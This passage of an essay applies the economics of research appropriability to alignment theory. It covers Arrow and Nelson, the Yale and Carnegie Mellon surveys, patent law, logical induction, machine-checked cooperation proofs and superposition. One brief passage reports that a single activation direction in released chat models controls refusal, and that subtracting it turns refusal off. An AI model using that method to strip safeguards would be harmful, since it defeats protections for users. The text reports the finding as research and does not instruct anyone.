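# Whether AI developers can capture the returns from alignment theory

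## How firms profit from research, and what a theoretical safety result is

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Universities and nonprofit institutes do much of it, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems do some as well. Those companies have investors, so how much theory they fund depends partly on how much of its value they expect to keep. Economists use the term *appropriability* for the degree to which a firm can keep the value its research creates. They have studied it for more than sixty years, and their terms apply to AI with little change.

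A firm's *private return* on research is what the firm gains from it. The *social return* is what everyone gains, including the firm. A *spillover* is value from one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. A thing is *excludable* if its owner can withhold it from people who have neither paid nor received permission.

*Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) describes the case of TiVo, which brought a digital video recorder to market in 1999. Its box combined a television tuner, a hard disk and an easy menu. TiVo had some strong patents but was slow to enforce them, and since every component was already familiar, rivals could take the box apart and build their own. Cable and satellite companies rented recorders to the households they already served and took most of the profit. TiVo made money briefly in 2005 and on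 and off afterwards, partly by winning patent suits. The social return was large, since millions of people changed how they watched television, but TiVo's private return was small. Each box was excludable, because nobody got one without paying, but the idea of combining those parts was hardly excludable at all. The cable companies also had *complementary assets* that TiVo lacked, which are the things a firm needs besides the idea to earn money from it.

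A *product innovation* is a new or better thing to sell, such as TiVo's recorder or a coding assistant that an AI developer offers by subscription. A *process innovation* is a new or better way of making something, such as a training method that brings a model to the same ability with less computing time. Customers never see the training method, but the developer gains because its costs fall. Most alignment theory that earns a developer any return does so as a process innovation. For example, customers don't buy a theorem about when an explanation of a network is correct, but the theorem may change how a company checks its models.

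Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, worked out what a process innovation is worth to an inventor who can prevent copying. In a competitive industry, every firm makes a unit at cost *c* and sells it at price *c*. An inventor finds a way to make it at a lower cost *c′* and licenses the method for a royalty on each unit. Firms can always go back to the old method, so they will never pay more than *c* − *c′*. If the saving is moderate, the inventor charges exactly that, the price stays at *c*, and the inventor earns (*c* − *c′*) times the number of units sold. For example, if the new method cuts a chatbot company's cost of answering a request from 1 cent to 0.8 cents, and the industry answers 100 million requests, the inventor earns the whole benefit of $200,000 in royalties. If the saving is radical, the inventor's most profitable price is below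 the old one, so buyers pay less and receive some of the benefit.

The calculation holds only if the inventor can collect the royalty. If every firm can copy the method for free, competition pushes the price down to *c′*. Buyers then get the $200,000, and the inventor has the same lower costs as every other firm.

### Why firms fund less research than society would want

Arrow set the copying problem aside for that calculation, but he thought it was serious. The standard argument that private firms do too little research comes from him and Richard Nelson, who published his version in 1959 in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*.

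Many people can use the same knowledge at once. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, traces this observation to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1813 that a person who lights his taper at another's leaves the other no darker. A ton of coal, by contrast, is gone once one firm burns it. David grants that teaching people enough to understand an idea costs something, but once they have learned calculus, for example, they can use it forever without using it up. So once an idea exists, it is wasteful for its price to keep anyone from using it. The ideal price is the cost of passing the idea on, which is close to zero, but a price of zero gives nobody a financial reason to look for the idea in the first place.

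Knowledge is also hard to withhold. Arrow pointed out that anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it cheaply and become a competing seller, and that a buyer cannot judge its worth before having it. Using information productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. The law gives only limited protection. Arrow gave the example of discovering that a metal resists great heat. A perfect patent system would charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, any chemist who hears the news and looks for heat resistance in related metals, and everyone who benefits from what the chemist finds, but no court could run such a system.

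A firm decides whether to fund a project by comparing the cost with its private return. It would turn down a $10 million project that returned $6 million to the firm and $24 million to society as a whole, even though society would be better off with it. A fourfold ratio like this is realistic. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimate that an extra dollar of research and development now yields about four times as much to society as to the firm that spends it, up from about three times in the mid-1980s. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, find a narrower gap once they count technology that firms transfer to each other voluntarily.

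Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which the US National Science Foundation defines as study without specific applications in mind. The output of basic research is mostly an input to other people's research. The firm that pays for it can profit only by keeping others from using it, which slows the later inventions that would have made it valuable. Nelson argued that basic findings tend to have uses in many fields, while most firms work in only a few. He gave Du Pont as an exception. It let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules without a product in mind, and his research led to nylon. Du Pont made so many chemicals that it was likely to profit from almost any discovery in the area.

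Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, tested the idea on French firms from 2000 to 2006. Firms active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic work, as Nelson's reasoning implies. Akcigit and his coauthors then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data and estimated that firms ignore 68 percent of basic research's spillovers across industries. That estimate depends on the model, in which firms also do too much applied research, so the problem it describes lies more in the mix of research than in the total.

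Risk further discourages firms from doing research. Arrow observed that nobody will insure a firm against a failed research project, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that do not answer to profit and loss would have to fund much of the work, as they already did for most basic research. He also saw that when a firm keeps a discovery to itself to profit from it, the discovery is underused. If that discovery makes AI systems safer, some systems stay less safe than they could be.

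In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his 1959 argument but gave up its assumption that basic researchers take little interest in practical problems. His study of the transistor had persuaded him that most modern science, including work that aims at deep understanding, takes place in fields with a practical purpose. Alignment theory fits that description well, since it uses the methods of pure mathematics to address an engineering worry. A developer therefore has more reason to fund it than the 1959 argument suggests, though the results may be just as hard to keep to itself.

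### Three bodies of theory, with a result from each

**Agent foundations** is the mathematical study of what it means for ideal or very capable agents to reason, decide and hold goals. One of its main results is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented in *Logical Induction* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

They wanted a sensible way to be uncertain about mathematics. Probability theory works well when the answer comes from looking, as with a hidden coin, but badly when it comes from calculating, as with whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which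 doesn't help a reasoner with limited time who has not done the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market instead of by the laws of probability. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A slow process issues proved theorems one after another. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trading strategy that a computer can run in reasonable time can earn unlimited profits while its possible losses are limited. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large *n*. A simple strategy could sell one share per digit, with a cap on how many bets it left open at once. It would collect 30 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in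 ten, so it would gain about 20 cents a share on average and its total profit would grow without limit. Prices that satisfy the criterion therefore settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that this one condition implies many properties that philosophers had wanted in a good reasoner. For example, the prices become logically consistent in the limit, and they come to describe the reasoner's own current beliefs accurately without paradoxes of self-reference. They also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, though they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the very long run.

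This matters for safety because some agents must deal with other programs. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, that such an agent needs some degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which concerns agents that learn among other agents, includes a proof that there exists an idealized predictor that can consult answers about its own computations.

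**Formal verification** uses machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets a written specification. Each proof is a file in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. If the checker accepts the file, the theorem holds, no matter who wrote the proof.

An example from AI safety concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Levine describes FairBot, a program that can read its opponent's source code. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and it is not obvious that any proof exists.

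Löb's theorem, a result in logic, can be used to prove that two FairBots cooperate. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, the theorem implies that it can prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. This follows from their code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S, and both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized arguments of this kind in Lean 4, a widely used proof checker, and their software automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. In practice, a FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Two copies cooperate if that limit is large enough, but finding an explicit figure is still an open problem.

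The specification here, that both programs play "cooperate", fits on one line, but "aligned" has no such one-line specification. A checked proof covers exactly what its specification states. Levine imagines a tool that returns a flawless proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant. A system that recommends videos has the same problem. Its makers want it to benefit viewers, but they specify "time spent watching" because they can measure it, and content that leaves people angry or anxious scores well.

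A specification of "aligned" would have to state what people want, and probably something about the model's own goals too. Goals are hard to infer from behavior, because the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a bad goal or a bad map. Levine reports that mathematicians can recover a system's picture of the world from its choices if they already know its goal and it performs well under many changes to its surroundings. Recovering both the goal and the picture of the world is impossible without further assumptions. Levine thinks narrower properties, such as how easily people can understand or steer a system, could be defined. For now, these are the kind of property a developer could hope to verify, and proving one would not show that the model is aligned overall.

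**Interpretability theory** is theory about how neural networks represent and compute things, and when an explanation of a network is correct. Much of it concerns superposition. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron. A *feature* is a property the network represents, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A language model with thousands of neurons in a layer seems to represent millions of features, too many for each to have its own neuron. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores each feature as a direction in the space of the layer's numbers, and that these directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

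Levine's smallest example has five features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both active, reading off feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2, whose direction is 72 degrees away. Higher dimensions have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If only *s* of *m* possible features are active, a layer whose size is on the order of *s* log(*m*/*s*) is enough to recover them exactly, by a theorem from signal processing.

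That theorem assumes the directions are already known, but someone studying a trained network has to infer the directions and the features together from recorded activity. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a simpler network that learns to rebuild the original's activity from as few directions as possible.

Researchers now treat superposition as real. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, considers it established for at least some networks, based on small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that theoretical work since 2025 has connected superposition with scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls predictably as the model grows, and that experiments on language models support the connection.

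The theory is much weaker on whether a given explanation is right. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to meaningful features that have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Researchers have built networks by hand that compute more features than they have neurons, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has proved that ordinary training produces them. Levine raises the doubt that matters most to a developer, whether a sparse autoencoder finds the features a network uses or just a convenient description of its activity. The classical guarantees require the active features to vary freely across inputs, but in real networks certain features often appear together.

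Partial theory has still been enough for some practical results. Arditi and colleagues found that in several publicly released chat models, a single direction controls whether the model refuses a request. Adding that direction turns refusal on, and subtracting it turns refusal off.

### The five parts of a result

A theoretical result can be separated into its statement, its proof, the software built on it, the know-how to use it, and its application to one developer's own model. A developer may be able to keep some of these after losing others. The three examples divide into these parts as follows.

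| Part | Logical induction | Machine-checked cooperation | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Some algorithm sets prices that no efficient trader can exploit | These two programs cooperate with each other | A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if few are active at once |
| Proof | More than fifty pages of selected proofs and appendices | A file that Lean accepts | Recovery theorems from signal processing, for known directions |
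| Software | An implementation, too slow to be of use | The program that writes the proofs | Code that trains sparse autoencoders |
| Know-how | Skill in recasting a question about an agent as a market | Skill in writing a specification that captures what people meant | Skill in telling a real feature from an artifact |
| Application | No direct one, since the algorithm is impractical | A proof about one developer's own agents | A dictionary of features for one model, such as Claude 3 Sonnet |

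To keep a theorem's statement secret, a developer must tell nobody, so it cannot use the result to reassure customers or regulators, who would need to know what the theorem is. A theorem often fits in a sentence, so one careless conversation can give it away. Even a hint matters because, as David remarks, learning that something can be done is a step toward finding out how.

The proof is easier to hold back, since a developer can announce a theorem and keep the argument private. But scientists put less trust in results whose methods they cannot see. Formal verification might reduce that problem, because an outsider trusted by both sides could run the checker on a confidential file and confirm the result. Still, a rival who knows that a theorem is true can look for another proof, and AI systems now help with the search. Levine describes a style of mathematics in which AI systems take part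 in discovery and often produce a machine-checkable proof along the way. As such proofs become easier to produce, a developer gains less by hiding one.

Software is excludable because a company can run it on its own machines and release nothing. Someone who knows the statement of the underlying result can still write another version, at a cost that depends on how much of the difficulty was in the engineering. Know-how also matters. Nelson distinguishes a technology's body of practice from its body of understanding, and observes that in most fields people can do a good deal that they cannot yet explain. This is probably true to some extent of training sparse autoencoders, since there is little theory about what they find. Such practical skill is hard to convey in writing but moves with the people who have it, so a developer can withhold it only for as long as those staff stay.

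The application is the most excludable part. Building a dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet requires recordings of the model's internal activity, which only Anthropic and those it gives access can make. The dictionary would also be of limited use to a competitor. Levine describes small networks that learn the same mathematical task from different random starting points but rely on different pieces of the underlying algebra, which suggests that a dictionary for one model would describe another poorly. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up exclusive access, since anyone can then study the model's internals, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. The application gives its owner an *own-use benefit*, which is what a developer gains by applying a result to its own models, whether or not rivals also have the result.

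A developer thus has the least control over the general statement, which could make every company's systems safer, and the most over the application, which helps with only one company's. Economists at Yale in the 1980s and Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s surveyed research managers and grouped the ways firms protect their discoveries into four kinds: patents, secrecy, complementary assets and *lead time*, the period when an innovator is using a result and its rivals are not. Would any of these let an AI developer keep the value of a safety theorem, and for which part of the theorem? If not, do developers do too little of this research? Would a safety result that only one company can use still serve its purpose?

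## What the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys found

Before the 1980s, economists knew how firms profited from research mainly through studies of particular industries, such as aircraft and semiconductors. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) tried to cover American manufacturing as a whole in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, usually called the Yale survey. Richard Nelson, one of its four authors, later helped run a larger survey from Carnegie Mellon University. Both teams asked the people in charge of industrial research what keeps rivals from taking the profit when a firm comes up with something new.

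### The Yale survey

The Yale team ran its survey in 1983. Each questionnaire covered one line of business, such as computers or petroleum refining, and went to a manager who knew both the technology and the market. The team received 650 replies from 130 lines of business, a response rate of 42 percent. It asked managers to describe what was typical of their industry, so nobody had to reveal their own company's policy.

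Each manager scored six ways of protecting the advantage that an innovation gives, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), for new products and again for new processes. One of the six, moving quickly down the learning curve, means cutting costs faster than rivals by gaining experience sooner. The average scores were:

| Method | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
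| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Sales or service | 5.59 | 4.55 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so chance doesn't explain the gap between lead time and patents. Secrecy was the least effective protection for products but was more effective than patents for processes. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm wants people to see its new product, which rivals can then buy and take apart, while it can keep a process inside the factory.

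Alignment theory mostly pays off as a process innovation, so the scores for processes are the relevant ones, and they are less encouraging than the scores for products. In 34 of the 130 industries, no method of protecting a process scored above 5. The same was true of products in only 11 industries.

Patents worked well in a few industries. Drug companies rated product patents 6.5 on average, and theirs was the only one of the 18 best-covered industries in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues think this is because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, while it is hard to decide whether two parts of complicated machines do the same job in the same way. Computer makers rated patents only 3.4 for products and 3.3 for processes, communications equipment makers 3.6 and 3.1, and semiconductor firms 4.5 and 3.2. An AI system is much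 more like a complicated machine than a molecule, so these low scores are probably the better guide for AI.

The scale has no fixed meaning, since one manager's 5 may be another's 4. Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the study when it appeared, reanalyzed the replies and found that answers about patents differed clearly between industries, while answers about secrecy, the learning curve and sales effort differed little more than they would by chance. He also objected that some of the questions were about forms of success, such as a long lead time, that a firm cannot simply choose. His analysis implies that the average for all industries is about as good a guide to how well secrecy works in AI as the score for the industry most like it.

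The Yale team also surveyed only publicly traded companies, which left out most start-ups. Levin and colleagues thought patents might matter more to a small new firm, because its patents may be the easiest thing it has to sell.

### What copying costs and how rivals learn

The managers also estimated how much a rival would have to spend to match an innovation well enough to affect the market, as a share of the innovator's own research cost. For a major unpatented process, the median answer was between 51 and 100 percent in 104 of 127 industries. If a firm spent $10 million developing such a process, a rival would usually need to spend between $5 million and $10 million to catch up. Ordinary unpatented processes were cheaper to copy, with a median answer between 26 and 75 percent in 101 industries.

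Copying also took time. In 84 of 129 industries, the median manager expected a rival to need one to three years to match a major unpatented process. For an ordinary unpatented process, the median was a year or less in 74 industries. Managers most often estimated that only three to five firms could copy a major process at all. Patents raised the cost of copying a new drug by about 40 percentage points, but raised it by only 7 to 15 points for a major new product in semiconductors, computers or communications equipment.

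These figures are for copying a whole working process, including its engineering. Someone who reads a published theorem and its proof skips the search for them, which is often most of the work. The Yale percentages therefore apply more to the software built on a safety result, and the know-how to use it, than to the result's statement or proof.

In the Yale survey, managers' scores for lead time were almost unrelated to the time and cost of copying, and no statistically significant correlation reached 0.15. Levin and colleagues infer that a head start can be profitable even when rivals can copy quickly and cheaply. A developer might therefore still profit from being the first to use a theorem that any specialist can learn in a week, provided that being first brings a lasting advantage, such as customers who stay.

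The managers used the same seven-point scale to score the ways in which firms learn about a rival's new technology:

| Way of learning | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 |
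| Reading patents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Talking with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Respondents rated independent research the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology. It repeats work that someone else has done, but one manager told the survey team that studying a competitor's achievement can also help a firm's research in other areas, so the repetition may be less wasteful than it looks.

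For processes, people and papers mattered most in 43 of the 130 industries. Managers in this group rated hiring a rival's researchers 5.1 on average, talking with its employees 4.8, and publications and meetings 4.6. Levin and colleagues do not name the industries. Alignment theory probably belongs with them, because much of it appears in public papers and a rival cannot reverse-engineer a theorem as it would a product. If so, the Yale averages understate how easily rivals would learn of a result.

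### The Carnegie Mellon survey

For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent a questionnaire in 1994 to the managers of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States. They received 1,478 replies and analyzed 1,165 after dropping very small businesses. The sample included privately held companies, and its firms ranged from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000.

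Cohen and colleagues wanted answers with a clearer meaning than a score out of seven. They asked each manager to consider the laboratory's innovations over the previous three years, and to estimate for what percentage of them each method had been effective in protecting the firm's competitive advantage. Managers ticked one of five bands, from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, and the team averaged the midpoints. It also dropped the learning curve and added *complementary manufacturing*, which means the firm's own production facilities and know-how. The average percentages for all industries, and for computer makers alone, were:

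| Method | Products, all | Products, computers | Processes, all | Processes, computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0 | 44.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |
| Lead time | 52.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| Complementary manufacturing | 45.6 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 35.5 |
| Complementary sales and service | 42.7 | 40.2 | 30.7 | 23.5 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Other legal methods | 20.7 | 27.2 | 15.4 | 16.8 |

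Each column adds up to far more than 100 because firms often protect one innovation in several ways. For example, a firm may keep a product secret until launch and then rely on a patent and a head start.

Across all industries, secrecy protected about half of both product and process innovations. Every other method worked less often for processes than for products, so secrecy was clearly the most effective method for processes. Patents protected fewer than a quarter of process innovations.

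Computer makers relied more on lead time to protect their products than the average firm did. For processes, they rated secrecy and lead time almost equally. But only 25 computer laboratories answered about products and 20 about processes. If their answers varied as much as other respondents' did, each average has a standard error of roughly six to eight points. The three-point gap between secrecy and patents for products is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the 17-point gap between lead time and secrecy is only suggestive. Semiconductor firms relied more on secrecy, at 60 percent for products and 57.5 percent for processes. Makers of communications equipment relied on lead time, at 66 percent for products and 43 percent for processes.

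The percentages don't measure how much money each method protected. Cohen and colleagues point out that a few innovations bring in most of the profit, so a method that protects only a tenth of innovations might protect nine-tenths of their total value.

Managers may also have misread the question. Johnson, Cohen and Junker (1999), in *Measuring Appropriability in Research and Development with Item Response Models*, compared the answers on patents with another item, in which managers gave the percentage of innovations they had tried to patent. A number of managers reported that patents protected a larger percentage than this, which is impossible. Some may have meant the share of their *patented* innovations that patents protected. Others may have treated the five bands as a simple scale from low to high. Johnson and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, so they used only the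 order of the bands and ignored the percentages. For the same reason, the survey's ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than a figure such as 35 percent.

### Four mechanisms, three strategies

Cohen and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to sort the methods into three groups. The first combined lead time with complementary manufacturing, sales and service, the second consisted of patents and other legal methods, and the third was secrecy. An industry that scored high on sales and service, for example, tended to score high on lead time, but those scores did not predict its score for patents. The team concluded that firms have three strategies. In the Yale data, the patent answers also varied separately from the rest.

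The link between lead time and complementary assets makes sense because a head start is worth more to a firm that can produce and sell at scale while the lead lasts. The economist David Teece had already argued in 1986 that an innovation's value to its owner depends heavily on complementary assets. But the grouping is approximate. The three groups account for 57 percent of the variation in industries' answers, and secrecy sometimes merged with one of the other groups when the team changed its method. Johnson and colleagues also found three groups, but lead time fitted weakly into its group, perhaps because most managers gave it similar scores.

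Lead time and complementary assets are still worth considering separately, because a theorem could give an AI developer lead time without complementary assets. The developer might discover a better way to check its models a year before anyone else, yet have no more computing power or customers than its rivals.

### The rise of secrecy

Nobody can convert a Yale score into a Carnegie Mellon percentage. A 5.11 for lead time is an opinion about how well it works in an industry, while 38 percent is an estimate of how many of a laboratory's processes it protected. The samples differed as well. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared rankings. To match the Yale sample, they kept only firms with sales of at least half a billion dollars, and they found 33 industries that they could define in the same way in both surveys. The number of these industries in which each method ranked first or second was:

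| Method | Products, 1983 | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1983 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Secrecy | 0 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| Lead time | 28 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| Sales and service | 32 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Manufacturing | not asked | 6 | not asked | 22 |

Patents gained a little for products among these large firms, after a decade in which American courts became friendlier to patent holders. Secrecy gained far more. The number of industries where it was among the top two methods for products rose from none of the 33 in 1983 to 24 in 1994.

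Cohen and colleagues did not think their wording had produced this result, because a 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation, which used a scale much like Yale's, put secrecy just behind lead time for products. Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans rated secrecy last, so the questions don't automatically lead to high ratings for it. The team did not know why secrecy had risen. It suggested that tougher competition may have made firms value their knowledge more, and that secrecy is cheaper and quicker to increase than a head start or a sales force.

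The fall in lead time for processes, from 31 industries to 10, is nearly as striking but harder to interpret. The 1994 list had an extra option, manufacturing, which ranked in the top two in 22 industries. Some managers in 1983 may have counted good production as part of lead time because they had no separate option for it. Adding an option can only push the others down, so it may explain much of lead time's fall, but it cannot explain why secrecy rose.

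### Newer figures, and software

Neither survey covered software companies, which resemble AI developers more than any manufacturer does. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) partly fills this gap with later data from a US Census Bureau survey that sampled more than 40,000 businesses a year from 2008 to 2015. Companies were asked how important patents, trademarks, copyrights and trade secrets (valuable information a company protects by keeping it confidential) were to them.

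Among all firms with five or more employees, 5 percent rated patents at least somewhat important and 14 percent said the same of trade secrets. The figures were 15 and 38 percent in information technology, which here includes computer hardware, software publishing and technical consulting, and 53 and 63 percent in the life sciences. Patents were at least somewhat important to 3 percent of the smallest firms and 34 percent of those with more than $1 billion in sales. The very few firms that obtain patents do 87 percent of all private research, so the low averages reflect ordinary businesses more than those that do research. Firms that rated patents as important did obtain more of them, which is some evidence that managers answer such questions sensibly.

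More recent figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, which covers firms that performed or funded at least $50,000 of research in 2022. The percentages of firms that called each method "very important" were:

| Industry | Patents | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 16.2 | 45.0 |
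| Computer systems design | 17.7 | 40.4 |
| Data processing and hosting | 25.0 | 47.8 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 31.1 | 48.9 |
| Scientific research and development services | 46.6 | 55.6 |
| All industries | 28.1 | 45.5 |

Trade secrets ranked above patents in every row, with an especially wide gap in software. Software companies also use contracts to protect their secrets. In 2021, 65 percent of software publishers used nondisclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal information, or noncompete clauses, which restrict employees from joining a rival. Only 17 percent used patents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*. These contracts target two of the channels in the Yale survey, conversations and hiring.

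These government surveys don't cover lead time or complementary assets, as Mezzanotti and Simcoe acknowledge. They can show that software firms value secrecy more than patents, but not whether either matters as much as being first or having the most customers. In 2008, Graham, Merges and colleagues surveyed American start-ups about seven ways of gaining a competitive advantage, and published the results in *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* (2009). The roughly 700 software entrepreneurs who took part rated patents last, and two-thirds neither had nor wanted any, as Communications of the ACM reported. Across software, biotechnology, medical devices and computer hardware together, being first to market ranked first, according to York University's summary of the results. Biotechnology firms rated patents highest.

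Start-ups were the firms that Levin and colleagues suspected of relying more on patents. The suspicion seems right for biotechnology and wrong for software.

### What carries over to alignment theory

Firms' low opinion of patents is the finding most likely to hold for AI developers. It appears in answers to several questions, from the 1980s to the 2020s, and among computer makers as well as software firms. The surveys disagree about what works best for processes. The Yale managers rated lead time well above secrecy (5.11 against 4.31), while the Carnegie Mellon managers rated secrecy well above lead time (51 percent against 38), so a developer that expects to profit from a better training or checking method can't learn from them which of the two to rely on.

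These results are opinions, and nobody measured what the innovations earned. Richard Schmalensee, another economist who discussed the Yale results, suggested that research executives know less about what happens to a product once it leaves their department, which would make their scores for sales and service the least reliable. There is some sign that the scores reflect something real, because Levin and colleagues report that industries whose best method scored higher also introduced new products and processes faster. However, those industries did not clearly spend a larger share of their sales on research, possibly because better protection discourages firms from spending on imitation.

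The managers in these surveys rated ways of protecting new products and processes, which combine an idea with engineering, equipment and trained people. Only the later parts of a safety result are similar, namely the software, the know-how and the application to one developer's own model. The surveys are reasonable evidence that secrecy and a head start can protect much of the return on those parts. They offer no direct evidence about a theorem's statement and proof, which are easier to pass on than manufactured products.

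The surveys also leave out research that firms chose not to pursue. Managers described innovations that their firms or industries had made, and a firm that expected to lose a project's whole value to rivals would probably have dropped it early. The remaining projects were, on average, the ones that firms could protect, so their scores are likely higher than those managers would have given to all the research they considered. This matters more for theory than for most research, because Arrow and Nelson expected firms to avoid theory.

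The Carnegie Mellon survey also errs in the other direction, because its answers leave out what a firm gains by using an innovation itself. The team asked whether each method protected the firm's *competitive advantage*, so an innovation that helped every firm equally would count as unprotected. Suppose a theorem about explanations of neural networks helps a company find a flaw in its own model before release, which saves it $20 million in repairs and lost business. The company keeps that saving even if every competitor uses the same theorem to check its own models. A manager filling in the questionnaire would have had to put the theorem in the lowest band for every method, although it had paid for itself.

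## Patents on theoretical results

Managers in both surveys rated patents as weak protection for processes, the kind of innovation that alignment theory mostly produces. Patents probably protect alignment theory even less, because the managers were judging patentable inventions and much of a safety result cannot be patented.

### What a patent grants and demands

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It normally lasts 20 years from the application and applies only in the country that granted it. Its numbered *claims* define what the owner controls, and a rival infringes only by doing everything listed in at least one claim.

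An invention must pass four tests to get a US patent. It must be of a kind that patents can cover, which lawyers call *eligibility*. It must be new, and it must not be obvious to someone skilled in the field. The application must also explain it well enough for such a person to make and use it. The patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months, so an inventor who applies usually gives up secrecy, even if the office later refuses the patent.

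Inventors can also lose the right to a patent by publishing before they apply. American law gives them a year after publication to apply, but most of Europe gives them no time. Garrabrant and colleagues published "Logical Induction" in September 2016. If it contained anything patentable, they could no longer patent it in Europe after that day, or in the United States after September 2017.

### Mathematics as an abstract idea

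American law allows patents on any new and useful process or machine, but the courts have long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and they treat mathematics as an abstract idea. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a quick method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal, which encodes each decimal digit separately, to ordinary binary. For example, the method converts 53 from 0101 0011 to 110101. The conversion had no substantial use except on a computer, so a patent on every computer use would in effect have been a patent on the formula.

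A formula can be part of a patentable invention. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that a method of curing rubber was eligible for a patent even though it had a computer use a well-known equation to keep recalculating when to open the press. The patent covered only that method, so others could still use the equation for other things.

*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) set the test that judges now apply. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge asks whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea. Alice Corporation had patents on a scheme in which a computer acts as a middleman between two traders, tracks what each can afford, and allows only the payments they can cover. The patents failed because using a middleman was an old business practice and the computer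 was an ordinary one.

The Court worried that one owner could keep others from using a basic tool that everyone needs. Arrow had doubted that any patent system could let a discoverer charge for every use of a discovery about a metal. Patent law doesn't let a discoverer charge for any use of a general theorem. Everyone can use it for free, which is good for the social return but leaves the discoverer with nothing to license.

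### Machine learning in the courts and patent offices

On April 18, 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, ruled for the first time on whether applied machine learning is eligible for patents. Recentive Analytics had sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and decide which games each television station shows. Recentive's lawyers, Dreyer, Guy and colleagues (2025), later attached the court's opinion to their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

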